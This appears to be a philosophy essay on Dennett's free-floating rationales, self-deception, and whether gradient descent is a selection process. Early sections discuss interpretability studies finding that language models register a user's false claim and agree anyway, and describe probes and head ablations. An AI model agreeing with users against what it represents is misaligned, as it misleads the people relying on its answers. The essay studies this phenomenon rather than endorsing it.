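# Free-floating rationales: whether natural selection and gradient descent have reasons

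## The question and the terms it needs

A free-floating rationale is a reason why a trait or behaviour is a good design, which also explains why the trait or behaviour exists, even though nobody ever represented that reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term for products of natural selection, such as a newly hatched cuckoo's habit of pushing its host's eggs out of the nest. On his view, there is a reason for the push, but neither the chick nor anyone else needs to have had it in mind. Whether there can be such reasons is now also a question about artificial neural networks, because training shapes what they do and researchers can compare a network's answers with the information inside it. The question also bears on an older dispute about self-deception, in which some hold that people deceive themselves only if they intend to.

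### Two cases

Suppose the police charge a young man with burglary. His father knows that a neighbour recognised his son and that a stolen watch turned up in the son's room. The father badly wants him to be innocent. He dwells on the neighbour's poor eyesight, never asks about the watch, and after some weeks sincerely believes that his son did not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a similar example, Allison, who believes, against most of the evidence she has, that her daughter has no learning difficulties.

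The machine case is a chatbot that agrees when a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Researchers call this sycophancy, agreement with a user at the expense of truth. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether models fail to detect such errors or register them and agree regardless. The study examined attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another, in twelve models from five laboratories. The heads that responded most strongly to false statements on their own were largely the same ones that responded most strongly to a user's false opinion (a median overlap of 67%). Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging facts (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway.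 The silencing test failed at 70 billion parameters, which Pandey attributes to redundancy among the heads, so the conclusion for the largest models rests on other interventions. Pandey uses "lying" in a purely mechanistic sense and makes no claim about intent.

In a second study, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. They copied internal states from the first situation into the second, layer by layer, and found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the user's opinion has its effect from about layer 12, whereas the model retrieves an answer only from layer 17 on. The opinion biases the retrieval, and the heads that retrieve answers then encode the wrong one. The model therefore does not seem to work out the right answer and then hold it back, although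 Chen and colleagues found something closer to that when the user merely asked "Are you sure?". The two studies can both be right, because a network could carry a signal that the user's claim is false without having the true answer ready for output.

The father himself ends up with the false belief, while the chatbot may mislead the user. In both cases, the resulting belief or output departs from what the evidence or the internal state supports, and a benefit might explain why. The benefit is comfort for the father, and for the chatbot it may be that agreement scored well in training.

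### Reasons and intentions

Most philosophers who write about reasons for action now distinguish normative from motivating reasons, and many add explanatory reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). Alvarez's *How many kinds of reasons?* (2009) shows why with an everyday case in which Sarah buys a new mobile phone because she thinks someone has stolen her old one. We can add that the old phone was under a sofa cushion all along.

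- A *normative reason* counts in favour of an act. A theft would have been a normative reason to buy a new phone, but there was no theft, so Sarah did not have that reason.
- A *motivating reason* is what the agent acts on. Sarah acted on the supposed fact that someone had stolen her phone.
- An *explanatory reason* is what explains why the act happened. Sarah bought the phone because she *thought* that someone had stolen the old one, and this is true even though the thought was false.

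Alvarez stresses that these are roles and that one fact can fill several of them. For example, Jess has an operation tomorrow. The nurse cites this as a reason for her to fast, and Jess later cites it to a friend to explain why she is fasting. Explanatory reasons do not need an agent. A rise in pressure can be the reason why an explosion occurred, but it is not the explosion's own reason for occurring. Dennett's rationales also have nobody acting on them, but unlike the rise in pressure, they are supposed to explain a trait by what is good about it.

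An *intention* is an agent's commitment to an aim that the agent represents and that guides what it does. This use of commitment draws heavily on Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans that shape a person's later reasoning. Someone who intends to visit her sister on Friday stops weighing other uses of Friday and starts looking up trains. A desire need not have this effect. The father can want his son to be innocent without having decided to do anything about it.

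The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes the intention to do something later, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. Most philosophers of action treat the first as a mental state and explain the other two through it, as the definition above does, while followers of Elizabeth Anscombe resist that order of explanation. A person can also do something intentionally without intending to do it. In one standard example, a man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern, learns that the water is poisoned, and goes on pumping. He poisons the household intentionally, though harming them was not part of his aim. Raz, in *Reasons*, connects intention to motivating reasons by holding that to act with an intention is to act for what appears to the agent to be a reason.

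### How a network learns, and how researchers read it

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. The smallest model in Pandey's study has about 1.5 billion of them. Training needs a single number, the *loss*, that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and then repeats:

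θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. Take a toy network with one weight and the loss L = (θ − 3)². At θ = 5 the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2(5 − 3) = 4. With η = 0.1 the weight moves to 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. Each step uses only the slope at the current point. Real training follows the same principle, but it estimates the slope from a small batch of examples and refines the rule.

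Language models learn in two different ways. In the first, the training text supplies the answer. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that follows in the text. If the text has "Canberra" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69. The model adjusts only to words that someone else wrote, not to its own answers.

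In the second way, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives a score for it, called the *reward*, from a person, a program or another model that predicts people's ratings. Training now raises a number instead of lowering one. In the simplest version the update is

θ → θ + ηR∇log p(answer)

where R is the reward and p(answer) is the probability that the model gave to the answer it wrote. A positive reward makes that answer likelier in future and a negative reward makes it less likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer, only a grade, and if the raters like agreement then agreement will earn reward even where the user is wrong. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, cite earlier work by Perez and colleagues as evidence that training on human feedback can amplify sycophancy.

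While a network processes a text, each layer produces further lists of numbers, its *activations*. An *internal representation* is a state inside a model that carries information about something and that the model uses in producing outputs. To look for one, researchers commonly train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The probe in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) has the form

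p(y = 1) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, y = 1 means that the reply is sycophantic, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher records activations for labelled examples, fits w and b to them, and tests the result on fresh examples. The network's own weights stay as they were.

Honest agreement with a true claim reads exactly like sycophantic agreement with a false one, so a probe may learn to detect agreement rather than sycophancy. To catch such probes, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes honest agreements as 29% of its non-sycophantic examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps only facts that a model judges correctly. This matters for the Sydney case because a model may otherwise agree with a falsehood simply because it lacks the fact, and its answer then wouldn't conflict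 with anything it represents.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a model, but the definition also requires the model to use it. The probe may also detect something narrower than its label suggests. Baez and colleagues trained a probe on sycophancy about facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.61 on sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.91. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to interfere with it and observe the outputs. Sycophancy rose when Pandey silenced heads that carry a signal of falsity, and it fell when Chen and colleagues silenced heads that carry the user's opinion.

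### Two views of self-deception

*Intentionalists* model self-deception on the deception of one person by another. A deceives B when A intentionally gets B to believe something that A knows or believes to be false, and on this view a self-deceiver does the same to himself. The father must therefore intend to bring about his own belief. This condition is called the *intent clause*, and intentionalists disagree about what the intention must contain. The clause separates self-deception from honest error and wishful thinking, and it helps to explain why people hold self-deceivers responsible. It also leads to the dynamic paradox. A person who knows that he is running a deceitful strategy seems unlikely to fall for it. Intentionalists usually reply by dividing the self. Some divide it over time. For example, an official might destroy the records of her crime and write false diary entries, counting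 on forgetting that she did so before investigators arrive. Others divide the mind into parts, so that the deceiving part stays hidden from the believing part.

*Deflationary* accounts don't require an intention. On these accounts, to be deceived is just to believe something false, and the father is self-deceived because his wish distorted how he handled the evidence. Alfred Mele's version is the most detailed. It originally treated four conditions as sufficient: the belief is false; the person's motives bias how he treats the relevant data; this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way; and the data he has at the time better support the opposite belief. Mele later added, among other things, that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance he is wrong. José Luis Bermúdez objects with the *selectivity problem*. People often strongly want something to be true and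 still don't come to believe it, so if no intention directs the bias, why does desire bias belief in some cases and not in others? Deflationists can explain why the bias occurs at all. Allison's belief quiets her fear, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their position, this function explains the bias without any intention. That explanation is similar in form to the one Dennett gives for the cuckoo.

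### The argument in steps

The argument that connects these materials runs as follows.

1. Natural selection yields reasons for traits and behaviours that no one represents, the organism included.
2. Gradient descent is a selection process in the relevant sense, that is, a process in which variants arise and some persist or spread because of their effects.
3. So where training produces outputs that depart from what a model internally represents, there can be a reason for those outputs that neither the model nor anyone else represents.
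4. Intentionalism requires that a self-deceiver intend the deception.
5. A reason of the kind described in steps 1 and 3 does, or does not, meet that requirement.

Step 3 depends on steps 1 and 2 and on real cases of departure, which is why the evidence about what models represent matters. The father's case does not depend on step 2. If natural selection shaped the human tendency to believe what comforts, the question in step 5 arises for him through step 1, whatever turns out to be true of neural networks. Step 4 only reports what intentionalists hold, so a deflationist can accept it and still think intentionalism is false. If the answer to step 5 is that an unrepresented reason can take the place of an intention, intentionalists can avoid the dynamic paradox, because the father has no plan to hide from himself. If it cannot, deflationists can use a free-floating rationale to explain his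 bias, and the intent clause is still not met.

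## How natural selection is said to produce reasons that no one represents

Dennett developed the idea over more than thirty years, often in work on other subjects, starting from the practical question of how to describe animals. *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (Dennett, 1983) offered students of animal behaviour the *intentional stance*, a method of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He illustrated it with the calls of vervet monkeys. But the method also works on creatures that surely do not reason, such as birds that behave as if they had thought through a problem a child would find hard. Dennett called the reasoning that the behaviour seems to show, but that the bird does not do, a "free-floating rationale".

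A few years later he used the cuckoo chick against the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, who held that our thoughts, unlike the states of a vending machine, do not owe their meaning to a designer's purposes. Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, made the claim part of a general theory of design and admitted that the term had apparently caused "terror or nausea" in many otherwise friendly readers. A 2009 paper adopted the phrase "strange inversion of reasoning" for the idea that competence does not need comprehension. Guarino (2018), in *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning*, applied the phrase to attention, which on his account results from processes of selection that need no inner overseer. Dennett returned to the subject at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), with the claim itself little changed. According to Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017),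 the book is about how minds come to exist and how they can ask that question. It uses butterflies' eyespots and beavers' dams as examples of things that have reasons the animals need not appreciate.

### How come and what for

In his 2014 essay "The Evolution of Reasons", Dennett separates two questions that "why" can ask. *How come?* asks what process led to something, and *what for?* asks what reason it serves. A pebble on a beach is round because waves have rolled it against other pebbles for centuries, which answers *how come?*, but its roundness isn't for anything. A ball bearing is round because a machine ground it into that shape, and also because round bearings let a wheel turn freely, which answers *what for?* William Benzon, who writes on cognition and literature, quotes the essay in *In Search of Dennett’s Free-Floating Rationales* (2015).

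Dennett argues that evolution starts with "how come" and arrives at "what for". The philosopher Joseph Rouse outlines this account in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*. Before life, the world had causes and many cycles, such as tides, seasons and repeating chemical reactions, but no purposes. Membranes then sheltered some of the chemical cycles from disruption, and some of the enclosed things persisted and reproduced better than others. Dennett thinks that from then on we can ask why their parts have the shape and order they have, and answer by saying what the parts contribute, without appealing to a mind. He calls natural selection an automatic reason finder that "discovers" and "endorses" reasons, but he puts such verbs in quotation marks because natural selection has no mind and no reasons of its own.

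### The broken wing, step by step

Ascribing a reason starts with a trait. In several species of ground-nesting birds that are not closely related, a parent responds to an approaching predator by fluttering away as if its wing were broken. The predator follows what looks like easy prey and moves away from the chicks.

Next comes the question of how the behaviour came about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that birds that put on the display raise 2.2 young on average, that birds that don't raise 2.0, and that the young behave as their parents did. The ratio of displaying to non-displaying birds then grows by a factor of 2.2/2.0 = 1.1 in each generation:

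ratio after n generations = (starting ratio) × 1.1ⁿ

If one bird in a hundred displays at the start, the ratio of displaying to non-displaying birds is 1 to 99. If that ratio grows by 10% each generation, about half the birds display after 48 generations, since 1.1⁴⁸ is roughly 97. This how-come story would be the same if the displaying birds did better for an unrelated reason, for example because the gene behind the display also sharpened their eyesight.

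Dennett works out what the display is for by writing the bird a soliloquy, a device he borrows from the biologist Richard Dawkins. The bird reasons that it can't protect its chicks once a predator finds them, and that this predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. The predator would like to eat the bird too, but will chase it only if it expects to succeed, which it would if the bird seemed unable to fly. So the bird should feign a broken wing. Dennett does not believe that any bird thinks this. He suggests that a more realistic soliloquy would have the bird feel a sudden urge to do its silly dance and wonder why, and he adds that even the wondering credits the bird with too much thought.

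The soliloquy is only a hypothesis until we show that variants without the benefit did worse, and did worse because they lacked it. If the same birds lived on an island where predators find nests by smell and ignore adult birds, the display would save no chicks but still use energy. The factor of 1.1 would drop below 1 and the behaviour would die out. If so, the display spread because it lured predators, and there was *selection for* luring. Dennett's example is the heart, which evolution favoured because it pumps blood and not because of the rhythm of its beat, though every heart has both properties. How finely we can pick out the property that mattered is a hard question. "Did worse" also has to mean more than bad luck. As Rouse explains, Susan Mills and John Beatty treat fitness as a propensity to leave offspring, because the actual number of offspring can depend on other things. If lightning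 happened to kill every bird that didn't display, the display would take over without having a rationale.

These birds feign a broken wing because it draws predators away from their young. To give this as the reason is to claim both that luring predators away is a benefit and that this benefit explains why the behaviour exists. If birdwatchers enjoyed the display so much that they fenced off the nesting site, that would also be a benefit, but it would not be part of the rationale unless it began to affect which birds left descendants.

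Dennett's answer to who recognised the reason, as Benzon quotes it, is "Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." If the bird turns out to be acting on a dumb reflex, Dennett moves the rationale from the bird to the evolving genotype rather than dropping it, because the power to deceive is why the behaviour evolved. This looks less odd with moths that have eyespots on their wings. Nobody supposes that a moth designed its own spots, but they are there because they fool predators. The moth's spots and the bird's display are both cases of *functional deception*, which means they exist because misleading others was advantageous, whether or not anyone intends it.

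### How much of the reason is the cuckoo's own

Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other species. As soon as a cuckoo chick hatches, it looks for other eggs and tries to roll them out of the nest, a behavior it inherited from cuckoos that did the same. The eggs would hatch into competitors for the food that the foster parents bring. A chick that left them alone would get a smaller share, and chicks like it would tend to leave fewer descendants. The reason for the rolling is that it removes rivals for food.

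The cuckoo chick is a clearer case than the bird that feigns a broken wing. A parent bird may nest for several seasons and could learn from what happens when a predator follows it. The chick has never shared a nest with a rival and has no adult cuckoo to copy, and if it succeeds, it will never find out what sharing would have been like. It is therefore very hard to see how it could have come to represent the reason for its push. Dennett assumes that the chick has no idea what the push achieves, but he thinks the rationale is beyond dispute. He thinks the open question is how far the rationale belongs to the chick and how far it floats free.

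Dennett treats creatures' appreciation of their reasons as a matter of degree. The chick is at one end, and a human murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why is at the other. Dennett accepts that the difference between them is vast but denies that a single line divides creatures that appreciate their reasons from creatures that don't. Dretske wanted such a line and tied it to learning.

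The broken-wing soliloquy shows why degrees make sense here, because it has several parts and a bird could be sensitive to some but not others. One bird might flutter at anything large that comes near. Another might flutter only while the predator is looking, and a third might also move closer when the predator loses interest. None of them could put the reason into words, but the third responds to much more of what makes the display work, so it would be natural to conclude that more of the rationale is its own.

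The blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) accepts Dennett's free-floating rationales but holds that a goal is the animal's own only when the animal itself recognises the link between the behaviour and the goal. Its example is ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest because they react to oleic acid, a chemical that decaying corpses give off, and have no concept of death or hygiene. Recognising the link requires *decoupled* representations, meaning that the animal's state for how things are is separate from its state for what to do. In the ant, a single state registers the corpse and starts the carrying, so the ant has nothing to reason with. This condition is compatible with much of what Dennett wants, because it settles whether an animal can reason at all but leaves open how much of a given rationale the animal grasps. The post adds that an animal's own goal can differ from the biological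 one, as when a person reasons carefully about how to have sex without ever thinking about reproduction.

### What kind of thing such a reason is

Dennett argues in the 2014 essay that free-floating rationales are no more mysterious than numbers or centres of gravity, though the term "free-floating" suggests something ghostly. He points out that there were nine planets before anyone could count, and that asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists.

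The centre of gravity is the more helpful half of the comparison. For masses m₁, m₂ and so on at positions x₁, x₂ and so on along a line, it lies at

x = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

If a very light rod 4 metres long has 3 kilograms at one end and 1 kilogram at the other, its centre of gravity is (3 × 0 + 1 × 4)/4 = 1 metre from the heavier end, and the rod balances there. The centre of gravity has a definite location, which we can use to predict how the rod will behave, but it is not an extra part and exerts no extra force. Similarly, a rationale is not an additional cause alongside the predators, the chicks and the birds' nervous systems.

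The comparison is weaker in two other respects. We have a formula for centres of gravity, and two people who use it on the same rod will agree, but we have no such formula for rationales. A rationale also presents a trait as good, whereas a centre of gravity isn't good or bad for anything. So the comparison makes it plausible that something can be real without being an object and without anyone thinking of it, but it leaves open whether facts about what is *good* for an organism are real in this way.

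In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett compares some products of evolution to forced moves in chess. When only one move avoids disaster, a player must make it if she wants to achieve her goal, although neither the rules nor the laws of physics compel her to, since she could always kick over the table. The same kind of conditional applies to living things. If an organism is to stay alive, it must take in energy, and it needs a boundary because trying to preserve the whole world would waste its effort. If it moves about in a transparent, well-lit medium, eyes are a very good solution, though not a forced one. These conditionals hold whether or not anyone has formulated them.

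Free-floating rationales also explain likenesses that have no shared history, such as those between eyes that evolved independently, as eyes have many times. Such a likeness is unsurprising when there is the same reason for it in each case. Dennett imagines making contact with intelligent beings on another planet. We would not be surprised to find that they accept 2 + 2 = 4, because arithmetic is right. We would be astonished if they wrote the number five as "5", and would conclude that there was some historical connection between us. Many shapes could serve as a numeral and there is no reason to prefer one, so two independent searches would almost never end at the same shape.

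The goal in the conditional, however, is just given. The fact that the push helps the chick survive gives neither the host nor us a reason to favour it, so if a rationale is a normative reason, it is one only relative to an end. The reason that explains a trait may also no longer count in favour of it. Dennett mentions the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout had a good engineering reason at first, though the circumstances that supported it lapsed long ago.

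### Whether the reason adds anything

Benzon accepts the biology but objects to the term "free-floating rationale", which he thinks turns a way of describing things into a thing. In ordinary use, "deceive" implies an intention to deceive, which birds can't have. He would be content with a technical sense of the word that drops this implication. According to Benzon, only a pattern of interaction between parent, chicks and predator exists in the world, and the rationale is an idea in the minds of the people who observe it.

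Benzon's second post on the subject, *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), argues that free-floating rationales are redundant. Once a biologist has spotted the pattern, he says, talking about a rationale doesn't make anything more predictable. In his view, we can explain the broken-wing display without mentioning a rationale. We need the costs and benefits of the various behaviours, and an assurance, partly from evolutionary game theory, that known mechanisms make the display plausible.

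Benzon also thinks soliloquies are so useful to biologists because they draw on the brain's abilities for dealing with other people. He compares this to how ancient orators memorised speeches by imagining a walk through a temple and placing a point of the speech at each stop, and how the illustrator Irving Geis studied molecules by imagining that he was walking through them. The usefulness of Geis's method doesn't show that molecules are buildings, and Benzon likewise declines to infer from the usefulness of the intentional stance that the things it is applied to are agents. This is a good argument against inferring a reason from the soliloquy alone. It is weaker where the evidence comes from how the variants fared, as in the island case, and the soliloquy only suggests what to look for.

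The best reply to the charge of redundancy is that rationales group cases that share no mechanism. Eyespots are wing markings, the broken-wing display depends on nerves and muscles, and nothing in their development links them. But both exist because they mislead predators, and grouping them this way lets us make predictions. Dennett argues that we don't expect moths to have eyespots where bats are the only predators, because a visual trick does little against a hunter that sees poorly. He admits that this prediction is so obvious that we may not notice we are making it. He also grants that we could describe natural selection without mentioning rationales, but the description would be cumbersome and we would miss the pattern that lets us infer what would have happened in other circumstances.

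*Nature's Mind* makes the bolder prediction that if decaying ants gave off a different chemical, ants would have evolved to respond to that one. A reader objected in the comments that the approach is good at explaining but poor at predicting, and that without oleic acid the ants would more likely have used a completely different strategy. The reader has a point, because a rationale is a better guide to the end than to the means. If corpses endanger the nest, we can expect ants to evolve some way of dealing with them, unless every way would do more harm than good, but we can't tell which way it will be.

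Benzon could accept all this and reply that the predictions come from the costs and benefits. They do, but a statement of the benefits, together with the claim that they explain the trait, is what Dennett means by a rationale. In 1995 Dennett let his readers choose the wording. They could treat a species as an agent, place the rationale in the process of selection, or avoid such vivid language altogether, and the logic of the analysis would be the same. So the charge of redundancy is mostly about whether to call the benefits a reason, which doesn't affect the predictions.

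### Whether purposes are already reasons

Rouse thinks the name matters. He reads Dennett as grounding reasons in the purposiveness of lineages that keep themselves going, and he accepts that they are purposive. Following Aristotle, he distinguishes activities with a goal outside themselves, such as building a house, from activities whose goal is their own continuation. Living things are of the second kind. Their processes succeed or fail by a standard that is not arbitrary, which is whether the organism's own life and lineage continue. On this reading, the push is good for the cuckoo because it helps continue the process that the cuckoo is. An artificial network in training does not maintain or reproduce itself, so if reasons depend on self-maintenance, training may not supply any, even if it is a kind of selection. If reasons require only that variants persist because of their effects,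 training might supply them.

But Rouse argues that purposiveness does not yet amount to reasons. A lineage has one goal, to continue in whatever form and by whatever means. Some populations survive because they change, and others because they change their surroundings. Biologists say that an organism has a reason for some behaviour only after they have held its present way of life fixed and asked what would sustain it, but lineages often survive by giving up their way of life. In the cuckoo's case, we do assume that cuckoos go on living at the expense of other birds, but we also assume the position on the board when we call a chess move forced. The argument makes the reason relative to a starting point, but it does not show that there is no reason.

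Sickle-cell anaemia raises a different difficulty. One copy of the gene variant protects against malaria, and two copies cause the disease. In the textbook model, people with one copy have fitness 1, people with none have 1 − s because of malaria, and people with two have 1 − t because of anaemia. Selection then holds the variant at the frequency

q = s/(s + t)

With the invented values s = 0.1 and t = 0.9, q is 0.1. If people mate at random, 18% carry one copy and 1% carry two. Rouse observes that there seems to be a reason for the population to contain this mixture, but no reason for any individual to have two copies. Similarly, R. A. Fisher's explanation of sex ratios gives no particular embryo a reason to be male or female. Dennett could reply that the rationale attaches to the protection of carriers, and that the disease is a by-product with a "how come" but no "what for". The example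 limits what has a rationale, but it doesn't show that the cuckoo's push lacks one.

Rouse's main complaint is that Dennett conflates three senses of "reason". There are reasons *why* molecules bond, but these are not reasons for the molecules to do so. A reason *for* moving a threatened chess piece is to avoid its capture. A reason *to* move it is that this helps to win the game, along with the ways winning matters to the players. Organisms other than people have only one reason *to* do anything, which is to go on. People take part in many practices with different goals, including families, trades, religions and sciences, and need to reconcile them. Rouse thinks reasons originate in that need and in the language that serves it.

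Rouse is adapting a view that goes back to Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, on which reasons belong to a game of giving and asking for them. A speaker who makes a claim commits herself to it, and others can ask what entitles her to it. If the father from the burglary case says that the neighbour has poor eyesight, his sister can ask how he knows, and whether he would dismiss the same witness if someone else's son were the suspect. On this view the chick has no reasons, because nobody can ask it for them. Rouse agrees, although he thinks Brandom's model of language is too detached from speakers' bodies and surroundings.

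Dennett's best defence uses a distinction, which Rouse himself sets out, between two ways of depending on people. A view can be lovely by human standards even if no human ever sees it, but nobody can be a suspect unless someone actually suspects them. If reasons are like loveliness, the cuckoo's reason could have existed without us, though we need our practice of giving reasons to understand what it is. Rouse answers that evolutionary models isolate one trait at a time, under assumptions that suit a research purpose, and do not add up to a single true account of the organism. He still accepts that the models capture real patterns, and that we legitimately make sense of animals by ascribing reasons to them. That is enough to explain a trait by benefits that nobody represented, but it does not make those benefits reasons in Sellars and Brandom's sense, which requires someone who could be asked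 for them.

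## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

Dennett's account of the cuckoo applies to neural networks only if training explains what a network does in much the way that natural selection explains why a cuckoo chick pushes eggs out of the nest. A network in training does not meet biologists' standard conditions for natural selection. It may meet looser conditions, but the looser they are, the less clear it is that a process meeting them supplies reasons.

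### Conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and many biologists and philosophers still use them to summarize it.

- *Phenotypic variation*: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- *Differential fitness*: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
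- *Heritability of fitness*: how much parents contribute to later generations correlates with how much their offspring do.

The broken-wing display in birds meets all three conditions. Some birds display and others don't, those that display raise more young, and the young behave as their parents did. A chatbot in training has one set of weights, which each training step overwrites, so there is no population and there are no offspring.

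Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that natural selection is one member of a larger family of processes. His motive is mostly biological. Pando, for example, is a grove of quaking aspen that has lasted for thousands of years by sending up new stems from a single root system. It may well have adapted to its site, but it is hard to say what its population or its offspring would be. On Arthur's account, a system undergoes *cumulative selection* if it meets these conditions:

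- *Variation*: the values of its features vary randomly over time.
- *Differential persistence*: some of its states last longer than others.
- *Memory*: how persistent the current state is resembles how persistent recent states were.

Changes that make the state more persistent last longer before another change replaces them than changes that make it less persistent, so the system spends most of its time in persistent states. Memory lets later changes build on earlier ones. Arthur shows that his conditions amount to Lewontin's when the system is a population of reproducing individuals.

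Arthur's main illustration, adapted from Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander, is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, that opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning all the wheels once a second until every letter is right at the same time would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found from left to right. There is only one lock and nobody copies it, so there is no population, which some philosophers, including Elliott Sober, hold that selection requires by definition. Arthur replies that "selecting" only implies several options, and that a diner can select a dish from a single menu.

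A sieve with finer and finer meshes sorts beads by size, but it doesn't meet these conditions because the beads never change, so no new variation arises. Spinning all the wheels afresh every time also fails, because it produces plenty of variation but keeps nothing from earlier spins.

### How well gradient descent fits

Arthur applies the conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, which uses random batches of examples. The network is the system and its weights are the features. The updates make the weights vary, partly at random because the examples are chosen at random. Weights far from their best values get large gradients and soon change, whereas weights close to them get small gradients and persist. For example, with the loss (θ − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1, the next update moves a weight at 1 by 0.4 and a weight at 2.9 by only 0.02. A low learning rate provides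 the memory.

Arthur concedes that this variation is not purely random, because the gradient biases it. He thinks that counting biased searches as cumulative selection "seems to do little harm". He compares them with selective breeding, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions although we wouldn't call it natural selection. He also says he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas.

The comparison with breeding is not very close. A breeder who wants woollier sheep can choose the woolliest ones as parents, but she can't make their lambs mutate towards wool. The direction comes from her choice among animals that already differ. In gradient descent the change itself has a direction, and no later stage discards the bad changes. A closer biological counterpart would be a species whose mutations tended to be the ones it needed.

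If each step used all the training data, the gradient would be exact and nothing would vary at random, but the weights would still move downhill. Randomness can help a network escape a poor solution, but it isn't what makes the loss fall. Persistence doesn't always go with success either. On a plateau, where the loss is high but almost flat, the gradient is close to zero, so the weights persist even though the network does badly. Arthur's conditions therefore describe stochastic gradient descent fairly well near a good solution, but the slope explains most of how the network got there.

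Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, fits training to selection differently, by treating the random initial weights as a large pool of variants. Gradient descent then strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. On this view selection happens only once, because training cannot produce new variation without disturbing what the network has already learned. Erden uses this to explain why networks lose old abilities when they learn new tasks. This account makes training sound rather like the sieve, except that training changes the weights, while a sieve leaves the beads as they were.

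### Competition inside a network

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, observed something like this in small networks that learned modular addition, which wraps around as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Networks learn to do it by arranging the numbers in circles. With p numbers, the circle with frequency k puts the number t at an angle of 2πkt/p, so different frequencies put the numbers in a different order around the circle. With 59 numbers there are 29 such circles. The random starting weights contain a faint version of every one, but typically only three to five remain after training.

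The circles that were strongest at the start were the most likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate. Ding and colleagues then changed the strength of one circle before training. It survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker. Circles that shrank less in the first few steps also survived more often, and networks with more room to represent each number kept more circles.

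This is the best evidence here that variants inside one network can persist at the expense of others. But the circles also depend on one another. When the researchers removed all but one circle, the network could no longer do the task. With two circles it still made considerable errors, and with three its loss was close to zero.

The frequencies are also mathematically equivalent, so a strong circle has a head start but isn't a better solution. The network needs circles to add, which would give a reason for having some, but there may be no reason for having these particular ones, just as there is no reason for the shape of the numeral "5". This was also a very small network with an unusually tidy task, where researchers could list the possible competitors in advance, which nobody can do for a chatbot's habit of agreeing.

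### The equation that selection and training share

The most ambitious case for treating the two processes alike is mathematical. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that biologists use to describe evolutionary change. Let each type in a population have a trait value θ and a relative fitness w, the factor by which its share of the population grows. The mean trait then changes by

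Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Cov(w, θ) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. E(wΔθ) is the average change within types, weighted by fitness, and covers cases in which offspring differ systematically from their parents. Deriving the equation takes no biology, because it only rearranges the definition of a change in a mean.

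In the bird example, suppose half the birds display (θ = 1) and half don't (θ = 0), and they raise 2.2 and 2.0 young respectively, as before. The average is 2.1, so their relative fitnesses are about 1.048 and 0.952, and the covariance is 0.024. The other term is zero because the young behave as their parents did, so the share of displaying birds rises by 0.024, from 50% to 52.4%.

Frank then splits the covariance in two. If we plot fitness against the trait and draw the best-fitting straight line, the covariance equals the slope of the line times the variance of the trait. For the birds that is 0.095 × 0.25, which again gives 0.024. With many traits, the slopes form a list f, the *force*, and the variances and covariances form a table M, the *metric*, which scales the force in each direction. Frank writes the remaining term of the Price equation as b, the *bias*, and adds random noise ξ:

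Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

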